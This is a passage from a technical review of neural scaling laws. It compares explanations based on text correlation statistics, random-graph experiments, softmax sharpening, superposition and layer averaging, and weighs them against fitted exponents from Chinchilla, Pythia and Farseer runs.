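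Their check of fast learning covers only contexts of up to 12 tokens, in one GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories. For each context length, they selected the training sets at least ten times larger than the horizon argument requires, fitted a floor to the loss, and measured how fast the loss approached it. The exponent was always larger than 0.185, as the theory requires. Longer contexts could behave differently because their tokens can combine in many more ways, and the fitted floors make the exponents uncertain. There is also no proof that gradient descent learns everything that can be inferred from the correlations. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledged this gap in the original argument.

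Some networks can also learn more than pairwise correlations between tokens would allow. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that convolutional networks matched to the random hierarchy model have twice the data exponent of transformers. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so once it has learned a grammar rule near the end of the text, it can apply the rule everywhere. It can then detect correlations between the last token and the hidden symbols, which are stronger than those between visible tokens. Each level of the tree then takes m times as much data as the previous one, instead of m² times. Networks without shared weights lost this advantage after the first two steps. It isn't clear that any architecture can do the same with real text, but if one can, its exponent would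 exceed g/(2c).

### Longer contexts and later evidence

The horizons in these experiments reach a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. At c = 0.88, lengthening a horizon from 30 to 3,000 tokens would take about 3,300 times as much data. Applying the formula to frontier models requires assuming that both power laws continue far beyond the distances tested.

There is now evidence that they do for g. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families to measure how much each doubling of the context improves prediction in books and scientific papers. If H_n − H_∞ falls as n^(−g), so does this gain, and because the gain is a difference between two losses, the unknown H_∞ cancels. The gain followed a power law over three orders of magnitude in context length, with no sign of a plateau. The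 exponents ranged from 0.27 to 0.38. The TinyStories value is within this range, and the WikiText value is just below it.

The exponent g depended somewhat on the model used to measure it. For books, it was 0.29 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.36 with the 70-billion-parameter one. If c is set to 0.88, purely for illustration, these values would give an α_D of 0.16 and 0.20, and halving the reducible loss would take 67 and 30 times as much data, respectively. A second estimate, from the information shared by adjacent passages, was about 0.06 higher for every model. So g is a reasonably stable property of prose, but it has not yet been measured precisely enough to determine α_D for a large model.

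According to the theory, a model trained on a finite corpus should gain nothing from context beyond the horizon n*. Lufkin and colleagues found no plateau in the range they measured, which includes passages of 64 kilobytes, so if the theory is right, the horizons of these models must lie beyond that range. One could test this by measuring c at long distances in a comparable corpus and calculating n*. A simpler explanation may be that a transformer that has learned to look for an earlier mention of a name can do so at many distances, without detecting a separate correlation at each one. In that case the horizon argument would underestimate how quickly long contexts become useful.

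In computer code, by contrast, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a kilobyte and then declined. In mathematical proofs written in Lean, the gain first rose to a peak at a few hundred bytes. Neither curve fits a single power law, so no single g describes the whole range. Where the gain is flat, uncertainty falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of the context. If correlations in code follow a power law, the loss should then fall by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in data while the horizon stays in the flat region. This would be a good test of the theory, since the spectral models give no reason to expect it.

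Two papers address why uncertainty falls as a power law at all. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a power-law decay from random grammars, in which a reader who sees more text becomes less uncertain about the grammar behind it. The predicted curves fit many measurements well, but the transition on Wikipedia is sharper than predicted, and with Qwen and Llama the uncertainty keeps falling where the predicted curve has nearly levelled off. Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2026) instead examines how the scaling law might follow from Zipf's law for word frequencies. That is in tension with the result for the artificial grammars, where word-like frequencies left the next-token exponent unchanged.

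*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) cites the formula and extends the correlation measurement from tokens to a network's internal representations. Lufkin and colleagues did not set out to do a full replication, which would require measuring g, c and α_D on a single new corpus.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined the order in which models learn at a much larger scale. They followed the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of data. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and levelled off again. The times of these drops followed an approximate power law, and adding up the drops reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. Tokens that depend on longer contexts tended to be learned later, as the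 horizon theory predicts. But learning time was also related to token frequency, so the runs are also compatible with the skills model, in which rare skills are learned last. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally frequent tokens that need different amounts of context.

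## Power laws without power-law data: random graphs and fixed exponents

The spectral theories assume a power law in the data's spectrum, and the text-statistics theory assumes two power laws in the corpus. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov removed all of these power laws from the data, and the loss still fell as a power law. In their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore go further, arguing that general features of transformers fix the exponents.

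### Random walks on a random graph

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair of nodes is joined with the same small probability. Barkeshli and colleagues used one with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, which gives a node 13 neighbours on average. A random walk on the graph moves repeatedly from the current node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Treating each node as a token turns the walk into a kind of text, and two-layer transformers learned in a single pass to predict the next token.

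This text contains no power law. All tokens are about equally common, correlations fade exponentially with distance, and the spectrum of the graph follows a semicircle. Nothing before the current token helps with the prediction. The loss nevertheless fell towards its floor with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. (The paper's labels are α_D for the size exponent and β_N for the data exponent.)

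For comparison, consider a learner that only counts how often each token follows each other token. At a node with k neighbours it has k − 1 free probabilities to estimate, which costs about (k − 1)/2 divided by the number of visits. It estimates rare nodes less well, but they also matter less, and the two effects cancel. Over the whole graph the excess loss is

(2 × edges − nodes)/(2D) ≈ 49,000/D,

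so α_D is 1, the variance-limited value. Halving the excess loss takes twice as much data for the counter and 2.5 times as much for the transformer.

An ideal learner with the built-in assumption that all neighbours are equally likely would do far better than either, because it would need to see each edge only once in each direction. After a million steps, fewer than one in 10,000 of these directed edges would remain unseen, and that share falls exponentially with further steps. The power law therefore reflects how the transformer learns rather than how much information the walk contains.

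The exponents changed with the graph:

| Graph | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Same, with unequal edge weights | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Scale-free, 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Same, with unequal edge weights | 2.17 | 0.85 |

In the scale-free graph, the number of neighbours follows a power law, yet the data exponent is almost the same as in the Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size. Graph size affects the exponent much more. So these experiments show that a scaling law doesn't need power-law data, but they don't support a fixed exponent.

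The individual fitted exponents deserve some caution, because they shifted with the range of the fit and Barkeshli and colleagues needed a careful search over training settings to get the graph results. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* warns more generally that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of over-constrained fits.

### From word pairs to web text

Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified real language in stages. The simplest text comes from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it. This is a weighted random walk on a graph of about 50,000 tokens and 33 million edges. The next stages use text sampled from one-layer and two-layer transformers, and the last uses the web pages on which the team trained these models. The estimated irreducible loss falls from 5.40 for the bigram text to 3.18 for the web pages, because the context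 becomes more informative.

| Training text | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Sampled from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Sampled from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Web text, standard parameterisation | 0.35 | 0.51 |

All rows but the last use maximal update parameterisation, a rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as the width grows. The size exponent α_N halves between bigrams and the two-layer samples, while the data exponent stays near 0.5. Moving to web text lowers α_N only in the last row, where the context length and batch size also differ. Training choices can therefore shift α_N as much as a change in the data can.

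### Learning to be certain

Liu and Gore combine three mechanisms, each with its own toy model. The mechanism for training time concerns the softmax, which turns a model's scores (logits) y_i into probabilities proportional to e^(y_i). A token gets a probability near 1 only if its logit exceeds all the others by a wide margin, so the weights have to grow large.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a single layer with a softmax that learns to copy a teacher of the same form. When the teacher's outputs are sharply peaked, the student's weights soon point in roughly the right directions. What remains is the slow growth of their overall scale, β. (This β is the spread of the logits and has nothing to do with the target exponent.)

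The exponent follows from a short calculation. Suppose the right answer is always certain and the student's two highest logits differ by βs, where s varies from input to input. The loss on one input is ln(1 + e^(−βs)), which is negligible unless s is below about 1/β. Only borderline inputs contribute. If their density near s = 0 is r, the average loss is

L ≈ r ∫ ln(1 + e^(−βs)) ds = (π²/12) · r/β.

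Gradient descent raises β at a rate proportional to −dL/dβ, so

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², which gives β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3).

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Halving the loss requires doubling β, which takes eight times as long. The density r changes only the coefficient, so the exponent doesn't depend on the data as long as borderline inputs exist. Liu and colleagues found the same exponent when they gave the inputs a power-law structure, and also in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

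Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) solved a version with gradient noise in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. They found that with a constant learning rate, the share of wrong answers also falls with exponent 1/3. Lowering the learning rate during training gives the share of wrong answers and the loss different exponents. If the rate falls as the inverse square root of time, the exponent rises to 0.42 for wrong answers and drops to 0.17 for the loss.

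The law holds only in a middle stage of training, when β exceeds about √(2 ln n) for n equally treated outcomes but is still well below the teacher's value. For language, Liu and colleagues put the lower limit at 4.55 and the teacher's value at 6.87 or more. If the teacher's value is 6.87, β can grow only 1.5-fold between the two, which takes about 3.4 times as much training. The real window may be wider, since 6.87 is a lower bound and averaging hides the many tokens that are nearly certain. But next words are often ambiguous, and Kühn and colleagues note that soft targets can mask the law.

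Measurements inside language models have also changed the explanation. In the Pythia models, the spread of the output logits grew at roughly the predicted rate and then stopped, while the loss kept falling. Liu and colleagues attributed the later progress to rotation of the weights. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) points instead to the softmax in attention heads, which sets how much weight each earlier token receives. It shows that a peaked softmax anywhere in a model can produce the same exponent.

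To test this, they trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the raw logits of another model, which bypasses the output softmax. The output logits levelled off, but the logits of some attention heads kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3), and the late loss followed the one-third law. This is good evidence that the output layer is not the only bottleneck, so a fitted exponent of 1/3 does little to identify which part of the network produces it.

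### More features than dimensions

A language model has to represent far more words and concepts than it has dimensions, so their vectors must overlap, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a toy model in which each input activates a few of n possible features, and the model compresses the input into m numbers and then reconstructs it. Feature i is active with probability proportional to i^−(1+α).

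With strong weight decay, the model keeps about m of the most frequent features and drops the others. The loss is then the total frequency of the dropped features, m^(−α), which matches the spectral law. If the training rule instead pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, the model represents all the features and they interfere with one another. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so each is 1/m on average. The squared overlap of two such vectors in unrelated directions is also 1/m on average, so the loss falls as 1/m even if the feature frequencies follow no power law.

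Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps this small. When frequencies fall steeply, the rarer features begin to matter, and the measured exponent becomes the larger of 1 and 2α. This rule was observed and has a plausible explanation, but it has not been derived. For tokens in text, α is close to 0, so the exponent should be 1.

Across four families of open models, Liu and colleagues fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also found that the squared overlaps between different tokens' output vectors fall roughly as 1/m, but this is weak evidence because random vectors behave the same way. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that measurements on the output layer do not show why the loss of the whole network falls.

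The series from bigrams to web text allows a rough check of the 1/m law, where m is the width. Its two-layer models grow only in width, and N is about 50,257m + 24m². Between widths of 128 and 4,096, N grows at a rate between m and m^1.7, so a 1/m law would give an α_N between about 0.6 and 1. The bigram value of 0.98 is within this range. The web-text values of 0.50 and 0.35 are below it, though the theory neglects interactions between width and training time that may be important in models this small.

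### Layers that average

In a transformer, each layer adds a small correction to a list of numbers called the hidden state. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare two ways ℓ layers could split the computation.

If a network's ℓ layers follow a smooth path in small steps, each step has an error of order 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to a total error of order ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss, which depends on the square of that error, falls as ℓ^(−3). If instead each layer makes its own noisy estimate of the whole transformation, the network averages ℓ estimates and the loss falls as 1/ℓ. Student networks with 6 to 48 layers showed both behaviours when trained to copy a 128-layer teacher. The exponent approached 3 after long training if the teacher's layers were all identical, and stayed near 1 if they were independent.

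Language models resemble the averaging case. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers rotate the hidden state by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and successive corrections are only weakly correlated. This is hard to reconcile with the random hierarchy model, in which a deep network learns one level of grammar per layer. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues suggest that the layers form a few groups with different functions, with averaging within each group. They can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same exponent.

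### What the three laws imply together

Adding the three terms gives

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E.

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Minimising c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ for a fixed N gives

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ),

so width and depth should grow in proportion. N then grows as m³, and the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as N^(−1/3).

In single-pass training with comparable learning-rate schedules and batch sizes, τ is roughly proportional to D, so the data term falls as D^(−1/3). Because the exponents for N and D are equal, the best N and D both grow as C^(1/2), as Hoffmann's team recommended, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Halving that loss takes eight times the parameters, eight times the data and 64 times the compute. This exponent of 1/6 is close to the 0.15 that Hoffmann's formula implies.

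Everything else depends on the coefficients. Liu and Gore estimate the best number of tokens per parameter at 60 ± 38 for Pythia, 36 for the Chinchilla runs and 21 for Farseer, a set of models trained to study scaling. They estimate the best ratio of width to depth for the Chinchilla runs at 64, but any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

### How well the fixed exponents fit

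The main fits in the position paper set the exponents to 1/3, 1 and 1 in advance and adjust only the coefficients. They show that these values are possible, not that the data prefer them. Fits with free exponents are more informative:

| Runs | Time or data | Size | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | 0.31 to 0.37 | | | |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.28 | 0.34 | | |
| Chinchilla, replication | 0.37 | 0.35 | | |
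| Chinchilla, depth study | 0.30 ± 0.01 | | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore | 0.34 ± 0.01 | | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | | |

The values cluster around the predictions, which is impressive for a theory that doesn't fit its exponents to data. But the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 12 times as much data, while the replication's 0.37 implies 6.5 times. The predicted factor of 8 lies between these estimates, but the range is wide enough to include many other predictions.

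The stated errors are also too small. Two fits of the same formula to the Chinchilla runs give data exponents of 0.30 and 0.34, each with an error of 0.01. Liu and Gore left out the ten Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss. They chose these cutoffs to make the fixed-exponent fit as precise as possible, then let the exponents vary in a fit to the remaining runs, so the second fit isn't an independent check. Even so, Farseer's size exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3.

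Pythia gives the best support for the time law, because it provides many checkpoints for each model and the curves for different sizes nearly coincide. It gives much weaker evidence about width and depth, because that fit determines three coefficients from six models, and Liu and Gore acknowledge that the range of sizes is limited.

Different formulas can give similar losses because a change in the floor can offset much of the difference between their other terms. For the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the fixed-exponent fit has a floor of 1.76 and gives a loss of 1.76 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 1.95, while Hoffmann's formula has a floor of 1.69 and gives 1.94. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41.

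### Do the data set the exponent?

Cagnetta and colleagues derived g/(2c) from text statistics and confirmed values of 0.185 and 0.141 on their two small corpora. Liu and Gore suggest that such exponents apply early in training, when a model's predictions are still flat and the softmax is nearly linear. The one-third law would replace them once the predictions become peaked.

The experiments don't fit this account very well. Cagnetta's team measured losses after many passes through the text, not early in training. On TinyStories, the fitted slope also became shallower with more data, but a change of regime should have made it steeper.

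A more natural distinction is between a shortage of text and a shortage of training steps. Repeated passes add steps but no new text, while single-pass training adds both. But this distinction can't explain a difference in exponents that persists at arbitrarily large D. A model allowed several passes over its D tokens can always stop after one, so its best loss is never higher than that of a single-pass model. If its reducible loss falls only as D^(−0.19), single-pass training on the same text can't follow D^(−1/3) indefinitely.

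In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law*, Liu and colleagues object that the text-statistics tests ignore the irreducible loss. This omission lowers both g and the measured α_D. A true exponent of 1/3 would be measured as 0.185 if 55% of the loss were reducible, and as 0.141 if 42% were.

Lufkin and colleagues' estimates of g, from 0.27 to 0.38, do not have this problem. Combined with the correlation exponents measured on TinyStories and WikiText, they imply an α_D of 0.14 to 0.22. The Chinchilla runs gave higher exponents, from 0.28 to 0.37, which also describe the loss above a floor. In the text-statistics theory, α_D cannot exceed g/(2c), so the theory fails for these runs unless correlations fade more slowly in Chinchilla's training text than in TinyStories and WikiText. For g = 0.33 and α_D = 0.28, c would have to be about 0.6 instead of 0.9.

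The universality view also has trouble explaining exponents that are too large. A softmax bottleneck should prevent the loss from falling faster than τ^(−1/3), but Barkeshli and colleagues measured data exponents of 0.36 to 0.55 for small transformers in single-pass training on web text. They chose the best learning rate from a grid for each run, so τ may not have been proportional to D. Exponents were larger still on the random graphs, where the mechanism may be absent because a graph has a finite list of contexts and no continuous range of borderline cases.

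The difference between training regimes therefore explains only part of the gap. The controlled experiments show that data can change exponents, which rules out universality as a general law of neural networks. Universality may still hold approximately for large language models, where fits that leave the exponent free give values fairly close to 1/3.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot is not evidence for the power-law spectrum that some theories assume. Those theories' successes on linearised networks and images still stand, because researchers measured the spectrum first in those cases. A spectral account might even apply to the random graphs, since Barkeshli and colleagues raise the possibility that power laws develop in a network's internal activations when the data have none.

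The two kinds of mechanism can operate together, and the slowest one then eventually determines the exponent. On the CIFAR-5M images, the spectral theory predicted a time exponent of 0.075 with frozen features and 0.14 with learned ones. Both are below 1/3, so the data would still determine the exponent even in a network with a softmax.
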